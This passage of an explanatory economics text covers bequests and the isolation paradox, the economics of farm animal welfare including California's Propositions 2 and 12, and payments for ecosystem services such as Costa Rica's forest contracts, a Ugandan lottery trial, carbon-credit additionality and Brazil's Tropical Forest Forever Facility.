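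Intermarriage also weakens the reason to leave a bequest. A person born eight generations from now will have up to 256 ancestors alive today. If one of them leaves more, the others can leave less, so the descendant gains little. Bernheim and Bagwell showed that in a large, closely linked population this could lead a whole generation to leave no bequests.

### The isolation paradox

Amartya Sen described a related problem in 1961, which he called the isolation paradox, and Stephen Marglin developed it two years later. It arises when people care somewhat about other families' descendants as well as their own.

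Suppose ten people can each save a coin that will be worth three coins to their heirs. Each person values a coin for her own heir at 0.3 of a coin for herself, a coin for somebody else's heir at 0.02, and a coin for another living person at 0.01. If only she saves, she gives up 1 and gains 3 × 0.3 = 0.9, so she spends the coin. If all ten save, she also gains 9 × 3 × 0.02 = 0.54 from the other heirs and loses 9 × 0.01 = 0.09 because her neighbours have less to spend. Her total gain of 1.44 then exceeds her total loss of 1.09, so she would sign a contract that made everyone save.

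Without a contract she still does better by spending her own coin, even if she knows the other nine will save. Sen (1967), in *Isolation, Assurance and the Social Rate of Discount*, distinguished this from an assurance problem, in which each person would willingly save if she were sure the others would too. Trust is enough to solve an assurance problem, but the isolation paradox requires enforcement, for example through taxes that pay for public investment.

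The paradox depends on how people value one another. If each person valued her neighbours' spending at 0.07 instead of 0.01, her losses would rise to 1.63 and she would refuse the contract. The paradox arises only if people favour the next generation more strongly when comparing strangers than when comparing themselves with their own heirs. That seems plausible, since a person gives up her own consumption to help her heirs but gives up nothing when a stranger helps his.

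A 2014 experiment by Oliver Hauser and colleagues supports the idea. Groups of people drew money from a shared pool, which was refilled for the next group only if the current group left enough in it. When people decided individually, a minority took so much that the pool almost always ran out. When groups voted on how much each person would get, the pools lasted. Most participants were willing to leave money for strangers who came after them, but they needed a rule that bound the others.

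Even a little concern for other people's descendants can greatly increase the weight given to welfare a century from now. *Cross-Dynastic Intergenerational Altruism* (Nesje 2022) starts from the rate of 1.5 percent a year that the economist William Nordhaus inferred from market returns for discounting future welfare. If people cared about the next generation 10 percent more than their saving implies, the right rate would be 1.2 percent. If they cared 20 percent more, it would be 0.9 percent, and welfare a hundred years from now would count 81 percent more than at Nordhaus's rate.

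Warr and Wright (1981) disagree in *The Isolation Paradox and the Discount Rate for Benefit-Cost Analysis*. In their three-period model, the government should use the market rate whether or not the paradox exists. Parents may leave less when the state provides for their children, which is one reason for caution about public investment, but the 13 cents that Altonji, Hayashi and Kotlikoff found suggests that parents would offset only a small part of what the state provides.

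### Families with nothing to leave

Even a perfectly altruistic parent can only pass on what she has. Suppose one parent has 900 coins, another has 9, and both give their child's welfare a weight of one half. If neither child has any other income, the first parent leaves 300 coins and the second leaves 3. The first child can then bid a hundred times as much as the second, even though their parents love them equally.

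Bequests carry present inequality into later markets, where some heirs have a strong market voice and others have almost none. Barro's model leaves this out because all its families are alike. The inequality would become more serious if full automation made owning assets the main source of income.

Emmanuel Farhi and Iván Werning studied this kind of inequality over many generations in *Inequality and social discounting* (2007). People in their models differ in luck, and society encourages parents to work partly by letting their efforts benefit their children. They explain that if a planner counts only the first generation's welfare, efficiency requires inequality to grow without limit, while everyone's consumption tends towards zero. The planner takes account of later people only to the extent that their ancestors care about them.

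### Counting children twice

Farhi and Werning's alternative is to count later people directly as well. With two generations, the parent's welfare is u(c₀) + βu(c₁) and the child's is u(c₁), where u is the welfare that a person gets from consumption c. If the planner adds the child's welfare with a weight of α, the total is

u(c₀) + (β + α)u(c₁).

The child now counts for more than she would through the parent's love alone. If β is one half and α is one quarter, she counts at three quarters, equivalent to discounting welfare at about 1.2 percent a year instead of 2.8. If the planner kept this ratio for all later generations, the eighth would count at 10 percent instead of 0.4. The social discount rate, the one a government uses for public decisions, would therefore be lower than the rate families use. *The Social Discount Rate* (Caplin and Leahy, 2000) also concludes that people discount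 the future too much and that governments should do more for it.

In Farhi and Werning's *Progressive Estate Taxation*, this reasoning leads to a subsidy on bequests, with the highest rate for the smallest ones. The subsidy raises what the next generation receives and makes a child's prospects depend less on her parents' luck. It doesn't help a child whose parents leave no money, but the same argument supports subsidies for education.

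Critics object that this counts the child's welfare twice, once as her own and once as her parent's. Suppose two children have the same needs, but one is an orphan. If a planner adds up everyone's welfare, including the pleasure parents take in their children's lives, a meal for the child with parents counts for more than a meal for the orphan. Few people would accept that as a reason to feed the child with parents first.

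Defenders can reply that a parent and child are two people, and that both are better off when the child does well. Farhi and Werning's argument also doesn't require adding up happiness in this way. They look for Pareto efficient outcomes, and the one parents like best is only one of these. In the others, children are better off and parents worse off. A planner who sets α above zero chooses one of those others, and setting it at zero is also a choice, which favours the parents.

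The critics' objection does not justify using the parents' discount rate either. A planner who wants to count each person once should leave out the parents' love for the child and count the child's own welfare. The child's weight would then be α alone, which might be higher or lower than β. If the planner weighted all generations equally, the eighth would count as much as the first.

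## Do buyers protect farmed animals?

Parents who save for their descendants give up money for people they care about, but few farmers feel that way about a laying hen. They expect to sell her eggs for a year or two and then replace her. How they treat her depends on how it affects the farm's costs and on whether egg buyers will pay for better treatment.

### How many hens to a cage

In a farm's accounts, an animal is an input, like feed or electricity. Suffering costs the farmer money when it kills the animal or makes it less productive, so farmers have good reason to prevent some kinds of it. But a farmer wants the most profit from the whole building, which is different from getting the most out of each animal. Productive animals are therefore not necessarily well treated, though defenders of intensive farming sometimes conclude that they must be.

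Suppose a farmer is deciding how many hens to put in a cage, and each extra hen lowers the number of eggs each hen lays by 10 a year. An egg sells for 10 cents, and feeding and replacing a hen costs $16 a year.

| Hens in the cage | Eggs per hen | Eggs per cage | Yearly profit, before the cost of the cage |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 300 | 1,200 | $56 |
| 6 | 280 | 1,680 | $72 |
| 8 | 260 | 2,080 | $80 |
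| 9 | 250 | 2,250 | $81 |
| 10 | 240 | 2,400 | $80 |

The farmer earns the most by keeping nine hens in a cage, although each lays a sixth fewer eggs than she would in a cage of four. Even if laying were a perfect measure of how a hen feels, farmers would still crowd hens to increase profit. The American egg industry's guideline calls for at least 67 square inches per caged hen, less than three quarters of a sheet of letter paper.

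Breeding has had a similar effect on broilers, the chickens raised for meat. Martin Zuidhof and his colleagues fed three strains the same modern diet. One strain had not been selectively bred since 1957, another had not been since 1978, and the third was a commercial bird from 2005. At 56 days the 1957 birds weighed 905 grams on average, according to the University of Alberta, where Zuidhof works. The 2005 birds weighed about 4.2 kilograms. Meat+Poultry's *Feed additives not fueling chicken growth* reports that the feed needed for each kilogram of growth fell by half between 1957 and 2005, while the yield of breast meat rose by 79 percent in males and 85 percent in females.

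Such fast growth strains the birds' legs and hearts. Toby Knowles and colleagues (2008) examined about 51,000 British broilers shortly before slaughter and found that 27.6 percent walked poorly and 3.3 percent could hardly walk. Farmers still choose these birds because the savings can exceed the losses. Suppose a faster-growing strain saves 40 cents a bird in feed and housing, but two more birds in every hundred die early, at a loss of $3 each. The deaths cost 6 cents per bird raised, so the farmer still gains 34 cents. A lame bird that reaches its slaughter weight costs the farmer little or nothing.

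Farmers slaughter more than 80 billion land animals a year, according to the UN's Food and Agriculture Organization, and about nine in ten of them are chickens. Nobody counts fish individually, so researchers estimate their numbers by dividing the tonnage by typical weights. Alison Mood and colleagues estimated that fish farms killed between 78 and 171 billion fish in 2019. Mood and Phil Brooke estimated the wild catch at 1.1 to 2.2 trillion fish a year between 2000 and 2019.

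### What buyers will pay

A farmer has no reason to insist on keeping nine hens in a cage if customers will cover the cost of keeping only four. In the example, moving to four hens costs him $25 a year per cage, which he would recover by charging 25 cents more for a dozen eggs. Shoppers who care about hens can therefore act as their proxies without winning an election or persuading anybody else. A farmer who finds a cheaper way to give hens a better life can also attract these shoppers.

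Faunalytics' *Presentation For The American Dairy Science Association* describes auctions run by the agricultural economists Bailey Norwood and Jayson Lusk. In these auctions, 300 consumers from three American cities used their own money to buy eggs and pork that differed only in how the farm treated its animals. Most participants believed that caged hens suffer, and most paid extra for cage-free eggs. On average, people would pay 95 cents more for a dozen eggs from hens with an aviary and pasture than for eggs from caged hens, and $2.02 more for two pounds of pork chops if the pigs had lived on pasture instead of in crates.

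Those averages are well above 25 cents, but an average can mislead. If four shoppers would pay $3.50, 20 cents, 10 cents and nothing extra, their average is 95 cents, yet only one of them will buy eggs that cost a dollar more. The egg market looks rather like this. *The price of happy hens* (Chang, Lusk and Norwood, 2010) used supermarket records and found that cage-free eggs cost 57 percent more on average, a premium most shoppers were not willing to pay. *Consumer Beliefs, Knowledge, and Willingness-to-Pay for Sustainability-Related Poultry Production Practices* (Lusk, 2018), a survey of more than 2,000 egg buyers, also found that the premium they would accept varied greatly.

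People in an auction are also thinking about the hens, while a shopper may be looking for the cheapest box of eggs, sometimes because she can't afford any other.

### What one shopper changes

A shopper can also stop buying. If she gives up eggs, the price falls very slightly, and other people buy a few of the eggs she would have eaten. Production therefore falls by less than one egg for each egg she gives up. The fraction is

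e_s / (e_s + e_d),

where e_s is the percentage by which production changes when the price changes by 1 percent, and e_d is the same figure for purchases. If production changes by 3 percent and purchases by 1 percent, the fraction is 3 / (3 + 1), or three quarters.

In *Compassion, by the Pound* (2011), Norwood and Lusk estimated that when a person gives up one unit of a product, production falls by 0.91 units for eggs, 0.76 for chicken, 0.74 for pork, 0.68 for beef and 0.56 for milk. Other buyers take up the rest, which by these estimates is less than half for each product.

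The philosopher Mark Budolfson objects that averages don't describe one person's choice. A supermarket orders chickens by the case and a farm fills its sheds in batches, so one missing sale almost never alters an order. The usual reply is that if a store cuts its order by 1,000 chickens whenever sales fall by 1,000, each lost sale has a 1 in 1,000 chance of triggering the cut, so the expected effect is one fewer chicken ordered. Budolfson answers that long supply chains contain so much waste and slack that the real chance is much smaller. Slack can delay a response, but production does follow large changes in demand, which are made up of single purchases. A shopper who doesn't know how close a store is to changing its order has no better estimate than the average.

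### Votes and purchases

In 2008 California voted on Proposition 2, which required farms to give hens, pregnant sows and veal calves enough room to turn around and stretch their limbs. About 63 percent voted in favour. Cage-free eggs were probably less than a tenth of those sold at the time, so many people must have voted against the way the eggs they bought were produced. In 2018 the state voted on Proposition 12, which set minimum floor space and banned the sale of eggs, pork and veal from farms anywhere that didn't provide it. *California's Proposition 12 Survives Supreme Court Challenge* (Tidgren) reports that this also won 63 percent.

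They may have been free riding, leaving others to pay for something they all wanted. Suppose a million households each eat the eggs of one hen, and keeping her out of a cage costs $10 a year. Each household values a better life for its own hen at $4, so it buys the cheaper eggs. But it values better lives for all million hens at $30, so it gains from a law that makes everyone pay $10. Like savers in Sen's isolation paradox, these households would accept a rule that bound everybody but won't act alone. If this is right, the voters understand what they are voting for, and their purchases understate how much they care.

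Another explanation is poor information. Egg boxes rarely show a cage, and many shoppers may learn how hens live only from a campaign. Lusk found that demand for cage-free and organic eggs rose in the San Francisco area as newspapers covered Proposition 2, with no similar change in Dallas. So information matters, though most Californians kept buying eggs from caged hens after the campaign.

Voters may also not have expected to pay. The second vote helps test this, because the first law had applied to egg producers since 2015. Conner Mullally and Lusk (2018) estimated that it initially raised California's egg prices by about a third, and later by around 9 percent. Proposition 12 won as large a majority as the first law had. Some voters won't have connected the price of eggs with a ballot ten years earlier, especially since bird flu also raised prices in 2015. Still, higher prices evidently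 didn't turn the public against such laws.

The repeated majorities are weaker evidence against a related idea, that people vote yes to express sympathy because a single vote almost never decides the result. Such a voter risks almost nothing by voting yes, even if she would hate to pay more for eggs. An experiment could test this by having small groups vote on which eggs all their members must buy, so that each vote had a real chance of costing the voter money. If support stayed near 63 percent, free riding would be the better explanation.

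### Pork under Proposition 12

Californians paid more for pork under Proposition 12. Lwin, Keller and colleagues (2026), in *Updated Evidence on the Impact of Proposition 12 on Pork Prices*, compared supermarket prices in California with those in states without such laws. The gap widened by 72.7 cents a pound after full enforcement began in January 2024, and it had not closed two years later. Loins went from 2 percent cheaper than in the rest of the country to 30 percent more expensive. Sausage, which the law exempts, cost 8.6 percent more in California both before and after enforcement.

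California's share of American pork purchases fell from 8.5 to 7.1 percent, a drop of about a sixth. Its share of sausage purchases also fell by about a twentieth, so the law may not explain the whole decline. Lower pork sales also don't always mean fewer farmed animals. One pig yields roughly as much meat as 35 chickens, so a family that replaces pork with chicken causes farmers to raise many more animals, most of them fast-growing broilers.

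Lwin and colleagues estimate that shoppers in California and Massachusetts, which has a similar law, spent an additional $403 million. Only about 30 cents of each extra dollar went to producers, and 16 cents went to packing companies. The other 54 cents went to firms between the packing plant and the checkout, which have to keep the compliant meat separate and may also have raised their margins.

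The number of sows that gained is harder to find out. The law requires 24 square feet for a breeding sow, compared with 14 in a typical gestation crate, the narrow stall that holds a pregnant sow. Farmers may still confine a sow around the time she gives birth, and the space rule doesn't cover pigs fattened for meat. Pork that met the standard averaged 5.3 percent of wholesale volume after enforcement began.

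Some of those sows would have had the space anyway. *Save Our Bacon Act an Assault on American Values* (2026), a fact sheet from the advocacy group Center for Humane Economy, claims that over 45 percent of American pork already comes from farms without gestation crates. Not all of these farms meet California's standard, but packers could have filled part of the state's orders by selecting pigs from farms that did. The law did not improve conditions for those animals, and California's shoppers are paying for conditions that already existed. Wholesale buyers paid 27 cents a pound extra for compliant pork before full enforcement and 52 cents afterwards, so existing supply probably wasn't enough. Only a count of sows in each kind of housing, before and after the law, would show how many left their crates.

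The change for hens is clearer. By 2024, about 40 percent of American laying hens were cage-free. California's law contributed, as did laws in other states and promises that campaigners extracted from supermarkets and restaurant chains.

### The pork industry's challenge

Pork producers from other states sued, arguing that California was regulating farms beyond its borders. The Supreme Court ruled against them by five votes to four in *National Pork Producers Council v. Ross* (2023). Justice Neil Gorsuch opened his opinion by asking what goods belong in a state's shops and wrote that "consumer demand and local laws supply some of the answer". The Congressional Research Service's *Supreme Court Narrows Dormant Commerce Clause and Upholds State Animal Welfare Law* (2023) explains that the Constitution, as courts read it, bars states from unduly restricting trade with one another. The producers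 asked the Court to bar state laws that affect business elsewhere even when those laws treat local and outside firms alike, and the Court refused.

Congress can still override the states. The Save Our Bacon Act would do this, and its supporters added it to the farm bill, a package of food and farming law. The House passed that bill by 224 votes to 200 on April 30, 2026, according to LegiScan's *US HB7567* (2026). In June, the Senate's agriculture committee left the Act out of its own draft. Negotiators from both chambers released a joint version without it on December 6, according to the Society of Environmental Journalists' *Congress Forges Compromise To Get Farm Bill Near Finish Line* (2026). As of December 8, Congress had not passed the bill.

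The compromise instead requires the Department of Agriculture to report on the state laws. Hoffmann (2026), in *Ag chairmen address omission of Save Our Bacon*, lists the report's subjects as producers, consumers, interstate commerce, market consolidation and food costs, a list that does not include the animals.

Some of the measure's opponents had money at stake. The New Lede's *Controversial Farm Bill measure targeting state animal laws heads to Senate showdown* (2026) quotes a group of senators who objected that an override would seriously harm farmers who had already paid to convert their barns. Those farmers sell at a premium only while the law keeps cheaper pork out of California, so the voters who passed it gave them a financial reason to defend protections for sows. An override would also be a good test of buyers, because if Californians kept paying for roomier housing once they could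 buy cheaper pork again, their votes would look less like an attempt to make everybody contribute.

### The demand for bacon

The Victorian writer Leslie Stephen thought that farmed animals benefit from the market, which challenges the assumption so far that they need protection from it. "The pig has a stronger interest than anyone in the demand for bacon," he wrote, because without that demand nobody would breed pigs. The philosopher Peter Singer, who discusses the remark in *Taking Life* (2011), calls this the replaceability argument, according to which meat eaters cause one animal's death but also pay for another to live in its place.

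Blackorby and Donaldson (1992), in *Pigs and Guinea Pigs*, examined the idea with economic models and ethical rules that take account of both how many animals live and how well they live. One rule of this kind counts a new life as a gain only if its welfare is above some critical level. Suppose that level is 1 and that people's and pigs' welfare fit on one scale, which is a large assumption. A farm can raise 100 crowded pigs with a welfare of 2 each, or 60 pigs with more room and a welfare of 6. People gain 300 from the meat of the larger herd and 220 from the smaller:

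- 100 crowded pigs: 300 + 100 × (2 − 1) = 400
- 60 pigs with more room: 220 + 60 × (6 − 1) = 520
- no farm: 0

Both herds are better than no farm, as Stephen would expect. But a farmer paid only for meat chooses the crowded herd, the worse of the two. Blackorby and Donaldson concluded more generally that, where raising animals for food is morally acceptable, an unregulated market produces too many of them. They also concluded that prices alone can't correct this, and that farm animals need a "bill of rights", meaning binding standards for their treatment. A tax on each pig would reduce the number of pigs without giving the farmer a reason to treat the rest better.

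The result changes if crowded lives are bad. If each of the 100 pigs has a welfare of −3, the total is 300 + 100 × (−3 − 1) = −100, and it would be better to have no farm. In *Compassion, by the Pound*, Norwood scored the lives of American farm animals from −10 to 10, giving beef cattle 6, broilers 3, pigs −2 and caged hens −8. These are one economist's judgements, and someone who gives more weight to lameness would score broilers lower. By Norwood's scores, though, the pig is a poor example for Stephen's argument, because the demand for ordinary bacon creates lives that are worse than none.

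Other critics reject the argument even for happy animals. If nobody breeds a pig, no pig misses out, so it is odd to speak of the pig's interest in being born. The argument also has an implication that most of its supporters don't want. *Consequentialism and Nonhuman Animals* (2020) notes that if farmed animals have good lives, it may follow that people are permitted or even required to breed more of them, which some philosophers find implausible.

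R. M. Hare and Gary Varner defended a more limited version, in which farmers may treat animals as replaceable if they raise and kill them with respect. Delon argues in *Valuing humane lives in two-level utilitarianism* that their case fails even if we accept their theory, and that the theory supports alternatives to animal farming. Even if Hare and Varner are right, their defence covers only farms that give animals good lives, and most shoppers buy from cheaper farms.

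## Can a market be created on behalf of ecosystems?

Shoppers who want better lives for pigs can buy pork from farms that provide them, but nobody sells most of what a forest does. A forest stores carbon and keeps soil out of rivers whether or not anyone pays, so its owner earns nothing from these benefits and loses no income from them when she cuts down the trees. Free-market environmentalists hope that better-defined property rights will attract buyers. Since the 1990s, governments and conservation groups have also tried to supply buyers.

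### Paying the landholder

These schemes pay for environmental services, also called ecosystem services, which are the benefits that people get from nature. A power company might pay farmers to plant trees that absorb carbon, or a tour operator might pay a village not to hunt in a forest that tourists visit. Wunder (2005), in *Payments for environmental services*, set out five conditions that such a deal has to meet:

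1. Both sides enter it voluntarily.
2. It covers a well-defined service, or a use of land that is likely to provide one.
3. The service has at least one buyer.
4. It has at least one provider.
5. The buyer pays only if the provider keeps delivering.

A payment for ecosystem services goes to a landholder for something that other people want from the land, so the ecosystem is not a party to the deal. Wunder (2008) added in *Necessary Conditions for Ecosystem Service Payments* that the provider must effectively control the service. A farmer who can't keep loggers out of her forest has nothing to sell, and neither do people who live in a forest but have no recognised claim to it.

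Wunder and his colleagues looked for such deals in Bolivia and Vietnam and found none that met all five conditions. Payment by results was the hardest condition to find. Many schemes paid in advance and checked loosely or not at all, and the money often came from donors rather than the people who used the service.

A buyer who wants to fund conservation that would not happen anyway should pay the people who would otherwise clear their land. Wunder expected the money to go mainly to landholders who posed a credible but moderate threat to nature.

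### Costa Rica's contracts

Wunder named Costa Rica as one of the few pioneers whose payments really depended on results. Its 1996 forest law recognised four services forests provide: storing carbon, protecting water, sheltering wildlife and beautifying the landscape. The main buyer is a state fund, FONAFIFO, which gets most of its money from a fuel tax. Some hydroelectric companies and other water users have also contributed.

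A landholder who wants to sell must show her right to the land and submit a management plan drawn up by a licensed forester. In the mid-2000s, a typical contract paid about $64 per hectare each year for five years if she left the forest standing. Nobody measures the carbon or clean water on each farm. The fund treats standing forest as evidence of all four services.

The forester certifies each year that the landowner has kept to the plan, and officials check some of the farms. If the landowner clears the forest, she loses her remaining payments. A forester who certifies falsely can lose his licence.

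Landholders join voluntarily, but drivers can't decline to pay the fuel tax, so the price does not show how much drivers value forests. The same 1996 law also banned most forest clearing, so the programme was paying many landholders to obey the law. The economists Juan Robalino and Alexander Pfaff estimated that in the programme's first years, less than 1 percent of the enrolled land would have lost its forest each year without the payments. Costa Rica's forests have grown back impressively since the 1980s, but most of that regrowth can't be credited to the payments, because cattle ranching had become less profitable and the state had created national parks.

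### A lottery in Uganda

Jayachandran, de Laat and colleagues (2017), in *Cash for carbon*, report a much clearer test from western Uganda. They used public lotteries to choose 60 of 121 villages for a payment programme that ran from 2011 to 2013. In those 60, a local conservation charity offered forest owners 70,000 shillings a year, or $28, for each hectare they did not clear. Owners had to enrol all their natural forest, monitors made spot checks, and the charity paid in cash at the end of each year.

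The researchers measured tree cover from satellite images detailed enough to show single trees. Over a study period averaging a year and a half, villages without the programme lost 9.1 percent of their tree cover, compared with 4.2 percent in villages with it. Only 32 percent of the owners enrolled, mostly because the others hadn't heard of the programme, didn't understand it or found it hard to join. Some feared it was a trick to take their land.

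The payments worked because they reached people who would otherwise have cut trees. Jayachandran and colleagues calculated that if the owners least likely to cut had enrolled instead, the same spending would have saved no forest. They also looked for signs that owners had moved their cutting to nearby land, and found none. A national programme might still push up timber prices and cause more felling elsewhere.

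For each eligible owner, including those who never enrolled, the programme prevented the loss of about 0.326 hectares. A hectare held 153.5 tons of carbon, and a ton of carbon becomes 3.67 tons of carbon dioxide, so the amount kept out of the air was

0.326 × 153.5 × 3.67 ≈ 184 tons.

Payments came to 20 cents a ton, and running the programme at a larger scale would have cost another 26 cents, for a total of 46 cents.

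That sum bought a delay, because the owners could cut the trees once the payments ended. In their main estimate, the researchers assumed that the owners would catch up over the following four years, for an average delay of three years. They valued the damage from a ton emitted in 2012 at $39, assumed that this damage would grow by 1.9 percent a year, and applied a discount rate of 3 percent. Each year of delay therefore reduces the present value of the damage by about 1.1 percent. A three-year delay is worth about $1.24 a ton, or $1.11 after allowing for the ten years or so that carbon takes to escape from felled trees.

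By this estimate, the benefit was 2.4 times the cost. It would have been only 0.8 times the cost if the owners had immediately caught up on the cutting they had put off, and 14.8 times if they had gone back to cutting at their usual pace. The ratio therefore depends more on what owners do after a programme ends than on the price per ton.

The programme probably left some people worse off. Owners patrolled their land more and let fewer people gather firewood there. The people they turned away were often poorer neighbours who had no forest to enrol and received nothing. Wild chimpanzees in the region's forests may have gained from the extra trees, but the researchers measured tree cover and did not measure the effect on chimpanzees.

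### Credits for trees that nobody would have cut

In Uganda, the comparison villages showed what would have happened without the payments. Most forest carbon projects have no such comparison. Their developers forecast how much forest an area would lose without protection, protect the area, and sell one credit for each ton of carbon dioxide they appear to have kept out of the air. Companies buy the credits to offset their emissions.

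If a developer forecasts that an area will lose 1,000 hectares of forest without her project, and it loses 300, she can sell credits for the other 700. But if losses in similar unprotected forests nearby suggest that the area would have lost only 350 hectares anyway, the project saved 50. The credits for the other 650 hectares, 93 percent of the total, have no additionality, because that forest would have survived without the project.

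West, Wunder and colleagues (2023), in *Action needed to make carbon offsets from forest conservation work*, checked 26 project sites in six countries for this problem. They compared forest loss at each site after the project began with loss in a "synthetic control", a weighted mix of several unprotected areas that had resembled the site beforehand. Most projects had not significantly reduced deforestation, and the rest had reduced it by much less than they claimed. For 18 projects with enough data, the researchers estimated that only about 6 percent of the 89 million credits expected by 2020 represented real reductions.

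Developers usually forecast deforestation by extending past trends, and actual deforestation was often lower than forecast even where nobody intervened. Developers also had some freedom to choose which region's trend to extend, and a higher forecast gave them more credits to sell.

The buyers have little reason to object. Someone who pays for bread and doesn't receive it will complain, but a company that buys a worthless credit gets the same certificate as it would for a good one, often at a lower price. The people who would suffer from the missing reduction are strangers to the buyer, and many of them are not yet born.

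Critics including the geographer Edward Mitchard argued that some of the comparison areas were poor matches for the projects and that the satellite data missed some forest loss. Those problems could change the finding for a particular project, but they would overturn the overall result only if they exaggerated the failures at most of the 26 sites. In late 2023 Verra, the largest certifier of such credits, introduced a new method that bases forecasts on deforestation across a whole region, using data that developers don't choose. This removes one source of inflated forecasts, though the forecasts can still be wrong.

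### Bees, coffee and pineapples

A payment can work as intended and still leave out much of an ecosystem. The ecologist Douglas McCauley argued this in *Selling Out on Nature* (2006). One of his examples was a coffee farm in Costa Rica, where Taylor Ricketts and colleagues had found that wild bees from two nearby patches of forest added about $60,000 a year to the farm's income by pollinating the coffee. Then coffee prices fell and the farm switched to pineapples, which don't need bees. The forest was as rich in bees as before, but the farm no longer had a financial reason to protect it.

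Cheap substitutes can have the same effect. A city that pays upstream farmers to keep its water clean can stop paying them if it buys a better filter instead. Julian Simon welcomed substitution because it protects people from shortages, but an ecosystem that depends on payments for its services can lose that funding whenever somebody invents a replacement.

Many species have no one who would pay to protect them. Wunder pointed out that a fast-growing plantation may store the most carbon while supporting little wildlife. McCauley gave the example of the Nile perch, which people introduced to Lake Victoria. It helped wipe out many native fish but became a valuable export. A scheme that paid for the lake's usefulness to people might have rewarded the change.

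McCauley also feared that payment would weaken people's moral reasons for protecting nature. Evidence suggests this can happen. In 1993 Bruno Frey and Felix Oberholzer-Gee asked residents of a Swiss community whether they would accept a nuclear waste store nearby. About half said yes, but only a quarter did when the researchers offered compensation.

Payments for conservation don't always have this effect. Krister Andersson and colleagues (2018) had 1,200 forest users in five countries play a game in which they decided how many trees to cut. Temporary payments encouraged them to conserve, and they did not become less willing to conserve once the payments stopped. This is evidence against a general rule that payment makes people care less, though a game lasting a few hours can't show what years of payment would do.

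Several scientists replied to McCauley in *Nature*. The ecological economist Robert Costanza wrote that people can value an ecosystem's services without privatising them or offering them for sale. Walter Reid and others argued that the economic case for conservation adds to the moral one without replacing it. Michelle Marvier and others noted that poor people may see conservation as a threat to their livelihoods, so telling them that nature matters for its own sake may not win them over.

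These replies answer the charge that valuing nature must corrupt people's reasons for protecting it. They don't help a species whose survival benefits nobody who can pay. Protecting such a species takes a donor who cares about it or a law that forbids its destruction, and neither depends on the price of the services it provides.

### Thirty-three trillion dollars a year

Costanza had earlier led the best-known attempt to put a value on all of nature. In 1997 he and twelve colleagues collected estimates of what 17 services, such as pollination and flood control, were worth per hectare in 16 kinds of environment. They multiplied each estimate by the total area of that environment and added up the results. The total was between $16 trillion and $54 trillion a year, with an average of $33 trillion, compared with about $18 trillion for the combined national products of all countries.

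The total value placed on ecosystems can't be what people are willing to pay, because it is more than they have. It also uses values for small changes to price the loss of everything. In an imaginary village with ten wells, people might pay 5 coins to restore one that had dried up, because the others are close by. Multiplying by ten values all the wells at 50 coins. Yet if all ten dried up, the villagers would give everything they owned to get one back, and no sum would persuade them to give up all ten for good.

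The economist Michael Toman called the $33 trillion estimate of the value of nature's services "a serious underestimate of infinity". If those services all stopped, nobody would be alive to receive compensation.

Defenders of Costanza's figure can point out that national accounts also multiply prices by quantities, and nobody takes a country's national product to be what its people would pay to avoid losing the whole economy. Read this way, the figure shows that the value of unpriced services is large compared with the value of what people buy and sell. A government can't use it to decide how much to spend on a particular forest. For that, an analyst needs to know what would change if the forest disappeared and who would be affected.

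### Four dollars a hectare

Brazil launched the largest current plan to pay for forests, the Tropical Forest Forever Facility, in November 2025. According to Carbon Brief's *COP30* (2025), governments and charities would lend $25 billion, private investors would lend $100 billion, and managers would invest the total mainly in bonds. The returns would go first to the private investors, then to the governments and charities as interest. The rest would pay up to 74 developing countries about $4 a year for each hectare of standing tropical forest.

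*TFFF*, a critique by the campaign group Global Forest Coalition, traces the $4 per hectare to the fund's expected returns, so it is not an estimate of what a hectare is worth. Paying for a billion hectares would take $4 billion a year, so the fund's $125 billion in investments would have to earn about 3.2 percent after everyone else had been paid. If the markets do badly, the forest countries get less, even if they have kept all their forest.

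Under the 2025 draft rules, a country has to keep its average deforestation rate at or below 0.5 percent a year. Business & Human Rights Resource Centre describes the deductions for clearing. Each lost hectare costs the country $400 if its rate is below 0.3 percent, and as much as 200 standing hectares would earn, or $800, if its rate is higher. For a country with 10 million hectares, which would earn $40 million before deductions, this gives:

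| Forest cleared in the year | Share of forest | Deduction | Payment |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 ha | 0% | $0 | $40 million |
| 20,000 ha | 0.2% | $8 million | $32 million |
| 40,000 ha | 0.4% | $32 million | $8 million |
| 50,000 ha | 0.5% | $40 million | $0 |

A government that lets somebody clear one more hectare gives up $400 or $800, a much stronger incentive than the $4 a hectare that critics say is far too little to compete with export crops. But the farmer who clears the land doesn't lose this money. Governments would decide how to spend most of the payments, with 20 percent set aside for Indigenous peoples and traditional communities, whereas the Ugandan charity paid owners directly.

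WRI, an environmental research organisation, explains that the facility pays for standing forest, while carbon markets pay for reductions in emissions. Developers therefore can't profit from an inflated forecast. But the facility will also pay for a great deal of remote forest that nobody was about to cut. It also rewards countries that have always protected their forests, which a buyer interested only in additionality would not. The draft rules would count land as forest even if its trees shaded only 20 to 30 percent of the ground. Forest ecologists objected that companies could log a country's old forests heavily without the country losing its payments.

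The money has come in slowly. By November 12, 2026, the facility had raised $7.8 billion of its $10 billion target for the year, according to Carbon Brief's *Forest funding pledges fall short* (2026), and its backers were proposing a first stage of $50 billion instead of $125 billion. At the same 3.2 percent margin, $50 billion would earn $1.6 billion a year, enough to pay $4 a hectare on 400 million hectares. Norway's loan of up to $3 billion depends on the facility reaching $10 billion by the end of the year.

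Koop (2026), in *Fondo para proteger los bosques tropicales cumple un año*, reports that only eight countries have committed money and that no forest country will receive a payment before 2028. Negotiators are still working out how to monitor and penalise damage that thins a forest without clearing it. The charter adopted in July aims to divide board seats equally between forest countries and sponsors, according to the TFFF (2026). Indigenous peoples and local communities have an advisory council, whose chair can attend board meetings but not vote.

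### Biodiversity credits

A biodiversity credit is meant to represent a measured improvement in nature, such as a restored meadow. Buyers can compare carbon credits by the ton, because a ton of carbon dioxide has the same effect on the climate wherever it comes from. Biodiversity has no such common unit for comparing a hectare of English meadow with a hectare of coral reef.

England created demand for habitat by law. Since February 2024, most developers have had to provide habitat that scores at least 10 percent higher than what was there before they built. The official score multiplies a habitat's area by ratings for its distinctiveness and condition. Two hectares of grassland rated 4 for distinctiveness and 2 for condition score 2 × 4 × 2 = 16 units, so the developer has to provide 17.6. If there isn't room on the site, she can buy units from a landholder who improves habitat elsewhere.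 The score doesn't count animals, so it can rise even if a rare species disappears.

Demand also depends on how strictly the government applies the law. In December 2025 ministers announced plans to exempt sites smaller than 0.2 hectares, whose developers would no longer need to buy anything. Sales have been tiny where buying is voluntary. In 2023 the World Economic Forum thought demand for voluntary credits might reach $2 billion a year by 2030, but it estimated that buyers around the world had so far committed only about $8 million.

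### Accounts for gorillas

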